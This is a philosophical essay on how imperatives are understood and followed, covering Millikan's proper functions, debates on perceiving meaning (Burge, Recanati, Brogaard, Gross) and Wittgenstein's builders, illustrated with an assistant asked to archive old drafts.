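The American philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that words and sentence forms are for things in the same sense that a hammer is for driving nails, even while somebody uses it as a paperweight. Origgi and Sperber give this example of her idea in *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language* (2000). Like Skyrms's urns, her account relies on the principle that a response becomes more common because it has succeeded, but she applies it to whole languages and to speakers and hearers who have minds. She also holds that people normally understand one another without thinking about one another's intentions.

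### What a thing is for

Millikan's name for a purpose of this kind is *proper function*. Roughly, a thing's proper function is the effect that explains why there are still things of its kind. More exactly, an item A has F as its direct proper function if:

1. A is a reproduction of earlier items;
2. those items actually did F, partly because of the properties that A has inherited from them;
3. A exists because they did F.

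A heart pumps blood, makes a noise and adds to the body's weight. Earlier hearts did all of this, but only the pumping helped animals to survive and have offspring with hearts, so only the pumping is a function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, because it descends from hearts that pumped. In *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), Millikan stresses that her definition of function depends on an item's history, and not merely on what the item is disposed to do now.

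A thing can also have a function that it rarely performs. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex. Most reflex blinks may be useless, but the few that keep something out of the eye are valuable enough to have kept the reflex in the species.

So far, the definition covers only copies. A chameleon's skin contains a mechanism that hides the animal by matching its colour to what it sits on. If the chameleon climbs onto a patterned tablecloth, its skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern isn't a copy, yet it surely has the function of hiding this chameleon on this tablecloth. Millikan calls this a *derived* proper function. An item has one if it is produced by a device that has its own function and normally performs it by producing items like this one. When the mechanism goes wrong and turns the chameleon bright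 red, the red still has the function of hiding it, although it can't.

### Copying on both sides

People copy words and grammatical forms, but not usually whole sentences. On Millikan's account, speakers keep copying a form because they want the effects it has had on hearers. A new employee who hears colleagues say "archive" and sees files move picks up the word as a way of getting files moved. If nobody ever responded to the word, people would stop using it.

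How often hearers must comply to keep a form of words in use depends on how much speakers gain from compliance and how much effort asking takes. Suppose the user needs ten seconds to type the instruction about the drafts and ten minutes to do the job alone. Asking then saves time on average if the assistant complies more than once in sixty tries. So a form of words, like the eyeblink, can survive many failures.

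Hearers keep responding because they benefit often enough from doing so. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* (1998), Millikan suggests that pleasing the speaker is usually reward enough for doing as one is told. Speakers and hearers adapt to each other's settled habits through learning, much as a bird's song and other birds' responses to it have evolved to fit together through natural selection.

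Hearers can't learn their part by imitation, because nobody can watch other people understand and then copy them. According to Jacob, Millikan answers that people can reproduce a pattern by fitting their own part to someone else's, as in a handshake. The psychologist Michael Tomasello objects that adjusting to another person isn't arbitrary, so the result shouldn't count as a convention. Jacob observes that they are looking at different units, and Millikan's seems the right one here. Once everyone in the office says "archive", a newcomer has only one sensible way to respond, but another word would have worked equally well for the office.

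Millikan's notion of convention is much thinner than Lewis's. In *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998), a pattern is conventional if people reproduce it and it spreads partly through the weight of precedent, rather than because it works better than the alternatives. Most people need not conform, and nobody has to expect others to. Wearing white for tennis is conventional in many circles where nobody cares whether you do it. People can also follow a convention without noticing, as when they learn how far apart to stand in conversation because the other person moves if they get it wrong. The definition covers Burge's villagers, who believe that no language but theirs is possible, because they learned their words from one another and other words would have served them equally well.

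The history of an act does matter, though. A woman who happens to wear black to a funeral, without having picked up the practice from anyone, is not following the convention.

### What the imperative is for

On Millikan's account, the conventional pattern of giving an instruction begins with the speaker wanting the hearer to do something, and is complete only when the hearer has done it under the guidance of the speaker's words. An assistant who archives the drafts because the user said so completes the pattern, but a clean-up script that archives them regardless of the instruction does not. The hearer's action is part of the convention because speakers keep using imperatives only if hearers sometimes act on them. Millikan concludes that a function of the imperative is to bring about the action it describes.

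Complying with an instruction completes the convention but isn't compulsory. A chess player can stop and start playing dolls with the pieces. That may be rude, but it doesn't break the rules of chess, which only specify what counts as continuing the game. Similarly, an assistant who refuses to archive the drafts may break the rules of the office, but doesn't break a convention of English.

The account can also distinguish requests from other ways of getting people to do things, as Grice's third clause was meant to. Millikan calls a function *cooperative* if an act normally performs it through a response that itself has the function of completing what the act began. If a colleague archives some drafts only because the user has filled the shared disk, the colleague isn't trying to finish anything the user started, so filling the disk was not a request. When the colleague archives them because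 the user asked, the response does have the function of completing what the user began. The definition doesn't require anyone to recognise an intention, so it also applies to a dog that asks at the door to go out. Millikan thinks that the dog and the person who says "Open the door" literally share a purpose.

Speakers who don't care whether their instructions are followed are awkward for Grice. P. F. Strawson, who brought Grice's analysis into the theory of speech acts, noticed that someone whose job is to issue instructions may be openly indifferent to whether anyone follows them. For example, a department head may have to send round "Archive your old drafts" every month without caring whether anyone does. This is an instruction, though the sender doesn't intend anybody to do anything. Strawson suggested that such a speaker may be a mouthpiece for some other agency that does have the intention.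 Later Griceans weakened the requirement, so that the speaker need only intend to give the hearer reason to believe that the speaker intends the action, and intend the hearer to recognise that intention. Millikan's account seems to have an advantage here, because she can say that the sentence has the function of getting drafts archived, whatever the sender feels about it.

Derived functions help explain how a sentence that nobody has used before can have a function. "Archive every draft that the treasurer's cousin has annotated in green" isn't a copy of an earlier sentence, but its words and form are copies, and the function of the whole sentence depends on them. Similarly, a honeybee's dance can send other bees in a direction that no bee has danced before. Lewis's worry about bent grammars applies here too, because a word's past uses always fit more than one way of using it in future. According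 to Bar-On's *Summary Notes* on Millikan's book *Beyond Concepts* (2017), part of Millikan's answer is that things in the world come in natural clusters, which limit how people are likely to go on using a word. Millikan also accepts that precedent sometimes fails to settle what is correct. The appeal to natural clusters helps more with "cousin" than with "old", since drafts get older gradually and nothing in the world marks off the old ones.

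### Describing and directing at once

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or an inventory. If the bag doesn't match the shopping list, the mistake is in the bag, and if it doesn't match the inventory, the mistake is in the list. Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive, and counts the imperative as directive. But she thinks some representations are both at once, and names them *pushmi-pullyu representations* after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

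When a hen finds food, she gives a call that brings her chicks. The call's function is to make the chicks come and eat, so it is directive. It benefits them only if there is food where she is calling, so it is also descriptive. The call presumably leads straight to the action, without the chick first forming the belief that there is food over there, recalling that it wants to eat, and concluding that it should go. If the chick doesn't need a belief about the food, it doesn't need one about what the hen intends either.

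Lewis's critics asked whether the sexton's lantern reports that the British are coming by land or orders a land defence. On Millikan's view, such a signal could do both. Its directive content comes from what it gets receivers to do, and its descriptive content comes from what must be true for that action to be useful.

Millikan considers these signals more primitive than pure orders or pure reports. An animal that represents its goals separately from the facts about how to reach them must be able to combine the two by inference, because it can't use either alone. A hearer therefore has to do more to follow a plain imperative than a chick does to respond to the hen's call. The assistant has to combine "Archive the old drafts" with some knowledge of where the drafts are and how the archive works. But that knowledge is about files, and the inference may not need any premise about the user.

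People use pushmi-pullyu forms as well. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", the sentence directs the members to stop and leads each to expect that the others will stop too. Suppose they ignore the chair and debate three more motions. In one sense they did so after the meeting was adjourned, yet the chair's sentence also seems to have been false. Millikan explains both reactions by saying that the chair had made the move of adjourning, but nobody carried out the directive, and the expectations the sentence was supposed to produce would have been false.

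Strict orders work similarly. "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" has the grammar of a prediction, but Millikan suggests that its function is to give the hearer an intention directly, with no decision in between. A manager might say in the same tone, "The old drafts will be in the archive by three." The hearer has to notice that this isn't a forecast, and may need to know who is speaking and what authority they have to do so. But knowing that someone is the manager is different from knowing what the manager intends. Millikan says that in formal moves such as adjourning a meeting, people copy words in a context, which includes the speaker's position.

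### The form's purpose and the speaker's

Speakers' purposes still have a place in this account. Millikan thinks that human intentions have derived functions too, since an intention is supposed to help bring about its own fulfilment. A speaker who uses an imperative to get something done adds a second function to the one the utterance has from the history of its words and form. The two functions ordinarily coincide, and they must do so fairly often or the form would not have survived. But they can differ, as these variations on our example show.

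| Situation | What the words are for | What the speaker is after |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes an ordinary request | Getting the old drafts archived | Getting the old drafts archived |
| The user wrongly thinks that "archive" means "delete" | Getting them archived | Getting them deleted |
| The user is acting in a training video | Getting them archived | Getting the scene right |
| An impostor has planted a harmful program in the archive folder | Getting them archived | Getting the assistant to open the folder |
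| The user types "Achieve the old drafts" | Nothing that makes sense | Getting them archived |

The impostor case is like Millikan's own example, in which someone says "Open the door" only to set off a booby trap above it. Because the impostor's purpose isn't cooperative, it doesn't change the kind of speech act, which is still an instruction to archive the drafts. Jokes and misused words are less clear. Millikan asks whether jokingly asking someone to leave is really asking them to leave, and answers that we can say what we like as long as we don't mislead anyone.

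*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) objects to treating both kinds of purpose alike. It argues that even if intentions have proper functions, it doesn't follow that they are purposeful *only* because of those functions. That may well be right, but to describe the cases in the table, we need only agree that speakers have purposes and that these can differ from what their words are for.

Millikan denies that the hearer normally has to represent the speaker's purpose. According to Origgi and Sperber, she grants in her 1984 book that we can interrupt the automatic flow of talking, believing and doing as we are told, and do so when there is evidence that conditions aren't normal. "Achieve the old drafts" might provide such evidence, and an assistant who stopped to wonder what the user could have meant would be doing what Grice described. So on this view, Grice's account still describes what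 people do when communication seems to have gone wrong.

The theory of functions doesn't define what counts as following an instruction, so it leaves open whether the assistant should archive the draft that the chair wants to show.

### Understanding an instruction and refusing it

Origgi and Sperber accept the theory of proper functions but think Millikan is wrong about the function of the imperative. In their example, Julia sets a piece of cheesecake in front of Henry and says "Eat!" Henry has understood her if he grasps that she is encouraging him to eat it, even if he doesn't eat it. Speakers have much more control over whether hearers understand than over whether they comply. Understanding is therefore the more regular effect, and is more likely to be what has kept the form in use. They conclude that linguistic forms perform their function at an intermediate stage of comprehension. The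 imperative gives evidence that the speaker is presenting an action as desirable in some way, and the hearer uses this evidence to infer what the speaker means.

As Jacob notes, Millikan could reply that a function may go unfulfilled. Useless blinks don't show that blinking is for something else, and likewise Henry's untouched cheesecake doesn't show that imperatives aren't for getting people to act. This is a good answer to the argument from regularity, because Millikan defines a form's function as the effect that *explains* its survival, which may not be its most frequent effect.

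We can test an explanation of this kind by imagining each effect without the other. If hearers always understood imperatives but never complied, users would stop typing them. If hearers complied without a separate stage of understanding, as chicks do, the signals could stay in use indefinitely. So Millikan seems right that compliance is one of the imperative's functions. But a thing can have several functions, some of which serve others. Origgi and Sperber themselves remark that wings are for locomotion, which in turn helps animals flee or find food. Where hearers do have a separate stage of understanding, producing that understanding may be as much a function of the imperative as producing the action.

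That compromise doesn't yet support Grice's view. Origgi and Sperber describe the intermediate stage as the largely unconscious decoding of words, which comes before any conclusion about the speaker. They need a further argument to show that hearers must go on to infer the speaker's meaning.

The reply is weaker as an account of what Henry's understanding consists in, because pointing to an unfulfilled function describes only what he didn't do. Jacob suspects that Millikan would have to count every refusal as a breakdown in communication. She could perhaps say that the hearer forms an inner directive, a state whose own function is to produce the action, and that something else then overrides it, as often happens with desires. This is plausible for an assistant who starts towards the archive folder and then decides against it, but less so for a student who reads "Archive the old drafts" in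 a textbook and has no tendency to do anything. Millikan also holds that there is no content without some mood or attitude, which makes it harder for her to say that the student simply grasps what the sentence describes. Her account needs a state of understanding that doesn't incline the hearer to act, and the functions of imperatives don't provide one.

Origgi and Sperber also object that Millikan's account multiplies the meanings of almost every expression. "Eat!" can be an order, a piece of advice, or permission to somebody too polite to start. On their reading of Millikan, each of these is a separate convention with its own line of descent, and the hearer has to identify the one that the speaker is reproducing. They complain that she says only that hearers do this "by one means or another". Borg (2018), in *Millikan, meaning and minimalism*, raises a related worry. On Millikan's view,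 what a sign is for depends on the domain in which people use it. "Hit me!" is a request for a card at a blackjack table and a request to be struck elsewhere. Borg argues that the account may not settle disputed cases unless we can identify the sign, its function and its domain independently of one another.

Often it doesn't matter to the assistant which line of descent the words belong to, since an order to archive the drafts and a polite request to archive them call for the same action. It matters more if the assistant has just asked whether it may archive them. The same words may then only give permission, and the assistant could leave the drafts where they are without disobeying. Here the assistant's question seems to settle which line the words belong to without any hypothesis about the user's mind, although Origgi and Sperber would doubt that such cues are always enough.

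### Conflicts of interest

According to Jacob, Millikan also underrates how far the interests of speakers and hearers diverge. Millikan holds that most social cooperation benefits everyone involved, so we need no special explanation of why people keep listening despite the risk of deception. Jacob cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's observation that we can safely assume shared interests in small communities, but not on a large scale. Origgi and Sperber add that the hearers Millikan describes would look like people under hypnosis, and ask how they could avoid constant manipulation.

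The comparison with hypnosis is too strong, because on Millikan's account hearers can interrupt the automatic process, and forms survive even if hearers often don't comply. But hearers must have some way of telling when to comply. If they acted on every instruction, impostors would exploit them, and complying might soon stop benefiting them. Jacob is right that the general benefits of cooperation don't explain how hearers tell when to comply.

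Filtering instructions need not be part of understanding them. Jacob reports a proposal by Sperber and colleagues that people check both the content of what they hear and its source. An assistant can reject "Delete every file in this folder" because of its content. Rejecting the impostor's message is harder, since its content is harmless, and the assistant may have to consider whether the sender intends harm. That is mindreading, but the assistant already knows what the message tells it to do. It is asking about the sender's further goal, which Grice himself excluded from what a speaker means.

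### Why a form lasts and how hearers use it

Biologists distinguish *ultimate* from *proximate* explanations. An ultimate explanation of birdsong describes how singing has benefited birds, while a proximate one describes what triggers the singing and what happens in the bird's brain. Jacob classes Millikan's history of linguistic forms as an ultimate explanation. It explains why people still use imperatives, but not how a hearer gets from the words to the action.

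This seems correct, and it limits what the theory of functions can prove. The word "archive" would have spread through the office in the same way whether past assistants had complied out of habit or only after thinking carefully about what each user intended. Origgi and Sperber make the same point by imagining two species, one that communicates as Millikan thinks humans do and one that communicates as Grice thinks they do, and forms of words could have proper functions in both.

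Even so, Millikan's historical account weakens one reason for believing that hearers recover intentions, namely that nothing else could keep words and responses matched. Rewards for both speakers and hearers can do that. But her claim that human hearers normally don't think about the speaker is a proximate one, so it needs a mechanism, and she proposes perception.

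## Hearing meaning directly instead of inferring it

A tourist who half knows the local language has to attend to every word, guess at the gaps and infer what people probably mean. Leclerc (2012), in *Spontaneous Linguistic Understanding*, contrasts this with the same tourist talking to family back home, where understanding is fast, effortless and almost passive. Similarly, a fluent English speaker who overhears "Archive the old drafts" understands it at once and could hardly hear it as mere noise. If this understanding is a kind of perception, it provides the mechanism Millikan's account needs. But philosophers have drawn three different conclusions from the experience, and each needs separate support.

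### What hearers might perceive

Brogaard (2016), in *In defense of hearing meanings*, holds that fluent speakers perceive what utterances mean as well as how they sound. Like John McDowell, who took a similar view earlier, she thinks this removes the sceptical worry that many theories of what people mean would fit the evidence equally well if hearers had only noises and behaviour to go on. To establish her view, she has to show that the meaning is part of the perceptual experience itself, and not of a quick judgement that follows it. The view leaves open whether the meaning we hear is a fact about the words or about the speaker's mind.

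Millikan claims that we can perceive the world through language. Rain sounds different on a roof, on earth and on snow, and she thinks that "It's raining!" is simply how rain sounds when it reaches us through English. *Direct Perception Through Language*, a chapter of her 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, explains how this could work. At her home, a certain sound means that the dehumidifier has come on, which means that a power cut is over. A child might hear it as the sound of the power returning, without knowing that there is a dehumidifier. Similarly, a hearer could perceive the rain through the words without representing the speaker's belief, even though that belief is one of the links between the rain and the words. Millikan has to show that a speaker can be a link like the dehumidifier. She also has to explain how hearers tell which links are in place, since in her summer cabin the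 same sound means that the refrigerator is running and there is still some propane.

Burge and the French philosopher François Recanati need neither of these claims. They hold only that ordinary understanding involves no reasoning from premises about the speaker. Burge even denies that we perceive meanings. According to Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Burge thinks we perceive marks and sounds but *understand* contents. Burge uses "comprehension" only for immediate, automatic understanding. It covers words such as "archive" and "draft", which a hearer can understand without knowing anything about the situation. Names, pointing and irony often require what he calls interpretation, which is largely inferential and draws on context and general knowledge.

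By that standard, an assistant who hears "Archive the old drafts" comprehends most of the words but has to do more to find out which drafts. Recanati's position covers more of the instruction. He distinguishes *primary pragmatic processes*, which settle what a speaker says in a given context, from *secondary* ones, which work out what else the speaker means by saying it. If one folder of drafts is open on the screen, a primary process may select those drafts because they come most readily to mind. Getting from "The meeting is at three and the old drafts are still in the folder" to a request would take a secondary process. *Relevance-theoretic objections* (Recanati 2010) denies that primary processes are inferential, and the earlier *Does Linguistic Communication Rest on Inference?* (Recanati 2002) argues that communication is as direct as perception. Recanati has to show that context can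 settle what a speaker says without the hearer consulting any beliefs about the speaker.

### The case for directness

The usual argument begins with how understanding feels. Brogaard (2024), in *The rational roles of experiences of utterance meanings*, points out that we normally can't help hearing an utterance as meaning something. Sometimes the impression persists even when we know better. Cats in some videos seem to say "I love you", even to people who know that cats don't speak English. The reverse happens with Food Tongue, a language invented at a mathematics camp in 2004, in which English words for food have new meanings. "Apple oyster Food Tongue" means "I love Food Tongue", but an English speaker who knows that it means something still seems to hear a grocery list. Brogaard compares such cases with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after we have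 measured them.

Burge adds an argument about justification. We may trust our eyes without first proving they are reliable, as long as they are reliable and we have no particular reason for doubt. He thinks we have the same default entitlement to trust our understanding of what people say. Graham sets this out as two principles. Hearers may assume they have understood when they seem to have, and they may believe what they understand someone to have asserted. Neither principle requires a premise about the speaker's intentions.

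Burge is writing about assertions, but his principle about understanding seems to extend to instructions. He holds that hearers recognise an assertion by its grammatical mood by default, though other evidence can override this. The imperative could mark requests in the same way. His principle about belief is harder to extend, because he defends it by arguing that an assertion's intelligibility is some evidence that it is true, and intelligibility is not evidence that an order should be obeyed. So an assistant may be entitled by default to think that the user has asked for the drafts to go into the archive, but it will need a further reason to put them there.

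Burge once made the much stronger claim that a hearer who understood "Housecats are smaller than koalas" could know, without relying on sense experience for justification, that somebody had asserted this. He had given up that claim by 2011, but the default entitlement is unaffected because it never depended on where the justification comes from.

On this view, as on Millikan's, hearers start reasoning about speakers when something sounds wrong. Recanati says hearers use evidence about the speaker's beliefs and intentions only when the normal process "yields weird results". Brogaard discusses an example by Brendan Balcerak Jackson, in which Stella hears Atticus say that he has just bought a new goat. She knows that he hates goats and lives in a small flat that doesn't allow pets, so she concludes that she misheard him and that he may have bought a new coat. She reasons about Atticus only because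 the mention of a goat surprised her. In another of Balcerak Jackson's examples, the reason for doubt has nothing to do with the speaker. Susie's medicine can make "habit" sound like "rabbit", so when Elvis seems to say that he has too many bad rabbits, she should distrust her own hearing.

Doubt can also prevent a hearer from following an instruction. Dean Pettit imagines scientists who falsely convince you that they have scrambled your understanding of words for substances, such as "juice". In Brogaard's extension of the case, Lydia asks you to add cayenne and sage to the sauce. You hear the request correctly, assume she must want something else, and leave the kitchen. Pettit thinks you still understand such requests, and argues in *Understanding Language* that understanding doesn't even require belief. Brogaard replies that an impression you have good reason to distrust, and don't act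 on, falls short of understanding. Pettit seems right about comprehension, because the hoax hasn't changed your grasp of English. But Brogaard's version shows that to follow an instruction, a hearer has to rely on what they seem to hear. You lack confidence in your own English, and if you had it, you would need no further premise about Lydia.

### Unconscious inference

The standard reply is that hearers do infer what speakers intend, but unconsciously. This would feel exactly like perception, because we would be aware only of the result. Speed doesn't rule out inference either, since a specialised system could work out intentions quickly, without our being able to observe it or switch it off. Robyn Carston, in *Linguistic Meaning, Communicated Meaning and Cognitive Pragmatics*, distinguishes three possibilities: hearers might use their general ability to explain behaviour by mental states,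 a system for communicative behaviour only, or one for language only.

Burge's default entitlement doesn't answer this reply. It concerns what a hearer has to be able to justify, and Burge describes comprehension as non-inferential only at the level of the whole person. Hearers could be entitled to trust their understanding even if their brains calculated the speaker's intentions each time. Pettit likewise accepts that a complex psychological process underlies our hearing what people say.

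Gross (2022), in *Is there an empirical case for semantic perception?*, asks whether experiments could show that we perceive meanings. He points out that a quick, automatic step can lead from a perception to a thought without being either perception or inference. Petrified wood, for example, may still look like wood after you learn what it is, but vision may represent only its colour and texture, which you then automatically classify as wood. The impression that the cat is saying "I love you" could persist for the same reason.

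The Stroop effect is also inconclusive. People are slower to name the colour a word is printed in if the word names a different colour, apparently because they can't help understanding it. However, when they say the colour aloud, "put" and the nonsense word "hix" slow them down too, so some of the delay probably comes from preparing to speak. When they press a button instead, only colour words interfere. Even then, the interference may come after perception, while they are deciding which of the task's colours they saw.

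Gross thinks two other effects would be much better evidence. One is *pop-out*, in which people notice an item almost equally fast however many others surround it. Brogaard reports that "telephone" pops out from a grid of scrambled versions of itself. Gross objects that she gives no sign of having varied the number of scrambled words, which is how psychologists test for pop-out, and that earlier studies of related features failed to find it.

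The other effect is *adaptation*, in which long exposure to something changes how we perceive what comes next. After watching a waterfall, people see the rocks beside it drift upwards. Something similar might happen when people repeat a word until it seems to lose its meaning. Gross describes three experiments by Tian and Huber in which people made quick judgements about pairs of words. They slowed down when they had to match a repeated category name, such as "fruit", with members of the category. They didn't slow down when the category stayed the same but its name never appeared, or when they only had to say whether two words were identical. So repetition seems to weaken the link between the word and its meaning. Gross doubts that this is true adaptation, partly because repeating a word produces nothing that corresponds to the drifting rocks.

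He also argues that clear cases of perception lack logical structure. We can see that a folder is open, but it is hard to say what seeing an "if" would be. Yet people easily understand "If the meeting is off, leave the drafts where they are."

The evidence therefore gives little support to Brogaard's claim that we literally perceive meanings. It gives more support to Recanati's account, which requires only that the process not be inferential. But none of these experiments tests whether the process uses information about the speaker. We could test this by varying what the hearer believes about the speaker while keeping the words and surroundings the same. Suppose the assistant can see two folders of old drafts and knows that the user has seen only one of them. If the assistant immediately thinks of the folder the user has seen, and no habit or earlier remark favours it, the process probably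 uses information about what the user knows. An assistant who first considers both folders, and rules one out only on reflection, would fit Recanati's account better. We could also test whether people who find mindreading difficult can still follow ordinary instructions.

### Can a request be about something we perceive?

Jacob raises three objections to Millikan's claim that we perceive the world through language. The first is that testimony lacks the detail of perception. When you see a cup on a table, you also see its shape, its colour and its position relative to you, none of which you learn if somebody in the next room tells you that there is a cup on the table. In *Hearing it rain*, Osorio-Kupferblum quotes Millikan's reply that language reduces the content of what we perceive but not the directness. That seems fair, since you may also learn only that there is a cup when you hear a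 clink from the next room.

Osorio-Kupferblum finds a deeper difference when we attend more closely to the sound. If you listen more closely to the dog Fido, you may learn that he is hoarse or agitated. If somebody says "A dog is barking" and you attend to the sound, you notice words and phonemes, but you learn nothing more about the dog. This suggests that hearing a report is unlike hearing the thing reported, but not that the hearer must think about the speaker. An assistant who needs to know more about the old drafts can open the folder instead.

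Jacob also objects that we understand people who talk about things nobody could perceive, such as the fact that there is no greatest integer. If Millikan's claim is meant to cover all speech, this seems to refute it. The objection is weaker against Brogaard's claim because, as Gross explains, a hearer can perceive that somebody has said 17 is prime without perceiving that anything *is* prime.

The remaining objection matters most for instructions. "It's raining" describes a fact, and we can at least imagine perceiving that fact through the words. When the user says "Archive the old drafts", the drafts aren't in the archive yet, so there is no corresponding fact to perceive. Jacob asks whether Millikan would accept a separate account of requests, on which understanding a request means intending the action most likely to comply with it.

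That suggestion fits the hen's chicks, but like Millikan's account of the imperative, it has trouble explaining how a hearer can understand an instruction and still refuse it. Henry understands "Eat!" without intending to touch the cheesecake, and an assistant can understand "Delete every file in this folder" without intending to delete anything.

Understanding an instruction is not the same as perceiving what is *to be done*, because a hearer can understand a foolish order perfectly without misperceiving anything. We do seem to see some things as calling for action, such as a glass about to fall off a table. But the glass needs catching only if it really is about to fall. Similarly, if the assistant perceived that the files were to be deleted when there was no reason to delete them, the assistant would be misperceiving the situation, despite having understood the sentence.

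More plausibly, the hearer perceives that somebody is *requesting* the action. This is true even if the action never happens, and the hearer can recognise the request and refuse it. Brogaard allows that we can hear the type of speech act, and says that the imperative strongly indicates an order or suggestion. This answer suits Brogaard's view better than Millikan's, because the hearer perceives something the speaker does rather than the drafts.

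It also leaves out the student who reads our sentence in a textbook, where nobody is requesting anything. For that case we need something like what Leclerc describes, direct access to the conditions that would satisfy a sentence of any grammatical type. An assistant who hears the user say the sentence also recognises that somebody is making a request. Neither grasping the conditions nor recognising the request seems to require reasoning about the speaker. But grasping the conditions isn't perceiving a fact, so we have no good reason to call it perception.

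### Perceiving an intention

If the assistant hears that the user is making a request, they may already be perceiving an intention. Brogaard often writes as if hearers perceive intentions, saying that they can be directly aware of "speakers' intended meanings". Some philosophers hold that we can see that a person is angry, or is reaching for a cup, without inferring it from how they look or move. Gross notes that if we also perceive what people mean, we can learn about a much wider range of mental states through perception.

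Showing that hearers don't reason about speakers is not enough to refute intentionalism. The claim that understanding an instruction requires recovering the speaker's communicative intention doesn't specify how the hearer recovers it. If the assistant hears the user's intention directly, the claim is true, even if understanding is fast and effortless. Harris would then be wrong that hearers infer intentions as the best explanation of what people utter, but Grice's clauses would be unaffected, because *recognising* an intention need not involve inferring it.

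Still, perceiving a communicative intention would be more demanding than perceiving anger, because the intention is partly about its own recognition. If Gross is right that perception can't represent an "if", it is unlikely to represent an intention with this structure. We also understand some instructions immediately without seeming to perceive anyone's intention. When a supermarket checkout plays the recording "Place the item in the bag", shoppers understand it at once. Somebody at the company presumably intended them to, but few shoppers think about that person.

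Shoppers could perceive a speaker's intention without representing it *as* an intention, just as people saw H2O before anyone knew enough chemistry to represent it as H2O. The intentionalist might answer that shoppers perceive intentions in this way, but that isn't mindreading. It is closer to what Millikan describes, with the speaker's mind as a link that the hearer need not notice.

Brogaard's view is harder to classify. She answers the objection from context, which *Hearing Meanings* (Gasparri and Murez 2019) also discusses, by holding that background information shapes what we hear instead of serving as a premise. Some of this information is about the world. Readers can interpret the headline "Squad helps dog bite victims" correctly by knowing what squads usually do, without knowing anything about the journalist. But Brogaard also includes expectations about what the speaker is likely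 to convey. If these are expectations about a particular speaker's mind, hearers are doing some mindreading, even though they aren't reasoning.

Brogaard attributes the fluent hearer's advantage over the tourist to perceptual learning. In a study she describes, students learned the meanings of 150 nonsense words, and a brain area that stores the look of familiar words came to respond to each one as a unit. Expert chess players similarly see whole configurations where novices see separate pieces. This is good evidence that training can enable people to recognise *words* immediately. But a new employee who instantly recognises "archive" as an English verb may still need somebody to show them what archiving a draft involves in this office.

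## Wittgenstein: following an order without interpreting it

A colleague teaching the new employee to archive drafts will probably archive one, let the employee try the next, and correct any mistakes. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that we learn our first words in much the same way, and that this teaching does not rest on any deeper explanation of the words' meaning. *Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) develops this idea in numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an imagined objector. Readers disagree about which claims are Wittgenstein's own, and therefore about how far his view is from Grice's.

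### The builders

The second remark describes a builder, A, and an assistant, B. A builds with blocks, pillars, slabs and beams, and has one word for each. When A calls "Slab!", B brings the stone he has learnt to bring at that call. Wittgenstein asks us to imagine that this is their whole language, and then that a whole tribe speaks it. A teacher trains the tribe's children by pointing to a slab and saying "slab", and they learn to fetch stones when they hear the words. The pointing may make a child picture a slab, but that is not the word's purpose. With different training, the same pointing would lead to a different understanding. If the teacher had praised children for standing on the slab, "Slab!" would be an order to stand on it.

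For Wittgenstein, "Slab!" is an abbreviation only in comparison with other English sentences, such as "Hand me a slab" and "Bring two slabs". An English speaker might say that A really means "Bring me a slab", but Wittgenstein asks why we shouldn't say instead that someone who says "Bring me a slab" really means "Slab!" A wants B to bring a slab, but wanting this doesn't consist in silently thinking a longer sentence, and the builders have no longer sentence to think. So B isn't missing part of a message that A keeps in his head.

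Wittgenstein also asks whether someone who acts on "Slab!" in the right way understands it by doing so. Taken alone, this would make comprehension and compliance the same thing, as they are for the receiver in Skyrms's urn model. But he says later that understanding a language is mastering a technique, and people can master a technique without using it on every occasion. He asks, too, when an explorer would say that the people of a strange country gave orders, understood them, obeyed them and *rebelled* against them. If B is on strike and folds his arms at "Slab!", he has understood the call. We can tell because he fetched slabs yesterday and will again when the strike ends.

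Millikan's account lacked a state of understanding that doesn't incline the hearer to act. An ability is such a state, and it also helps explain how a student can understand "Archive the old drafts" in a textbook. Wittgenstein says that he might not know what an isolated sentence was about, but he would know how people might use it and could invent a context for it. Hertzberg (2007), in *How do sentences do it?*, argues that a made-up textbook sentence has no addressee, so nobody can understand or misunderstand it, only handle it correctly as an exercise. That seems too strict, since the ability that lets the student invent a context is much the same one that would let them follow the instruction at work.

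However, there couldn't be a practice of giving orders if people always rebelled against them. Wittgenstein imagines people who seem to speak, but whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do. He says there isn't enough regularity for us to call the sounds a language.

### From the order to the action

An order is only sounds or marks, and the person given it has to get from these to an action. In remark 431, Wittgenstein puts in quotation marks the claim that there is a gulf between an order and its execution, which an act of understanding has to fill. In his example, I order someone to raise his arm, and I raise mine to make the order clear. This seems unambiguous until we ask how he knows that he is to make that movement. I might point from myself to him and make encouraging gestures, but these are only more signs, which he could also misunderstand.

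It is tempting to fill the gulf with whatever the speaker has in mind. Wittgenstein's objector asks how he is to know what someone means when he sees only the signs that person gives. Wittgenstein answers by asking how the *speaker* is to know what he means, since he has only the signs as well. This sounds flippant, but an argument in remarks 185 to 202 supports it. Those remarks concern rules such as "add 2", and Wittgenstein compares following a rule to obeying an order. Applied to orders, the argument is:

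1. To understand an order is to grasp which actions would count as carrying it out.
2. Suppose that a hearer can grasp this only by interpreting the order, that is, by putting another expression in its place, such as a paraphrase, a gesture or a mental picture.
3. Any expression can be taken in more than one way, including the new one.
4. So the new expression helps only if the hearer takes it in the right way.
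5. By (2), the hearer can do that only by interpreting it, which requires a further expression, and so on without end.
6. The hearer would therefore never understand any order.
7. But people do understand orders, so (2) is false. Some grasp of an order is not an interpretation, and shows in what we call obeying the order or going against it.

The argument depends mostly on premise (3). Wittgenstein supports it with the case of a person who naturally reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. The conclusion is modest. People may still interpret some orders, but they can't interpret every interpretation in turn. Wittgenstein also mentions an absent-minded man who hears "Right turn!", turns left, clutches his forehead, says "Oh! *right* turn" and turns right. It would be odd to say that an interpretation had just occurred to him.

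Wittgenstein first suggests that we follow a signpost not by interpreting it but because our training leads us to react to it in a certain way. He then objects that this explains only how we came to follow signposts, not what following one consists in. So he adds that a person goes by a signpost only where people regularly use signposts, as a *custom*. For the same reason, he thinks people could not have given or understood an order only once in history.

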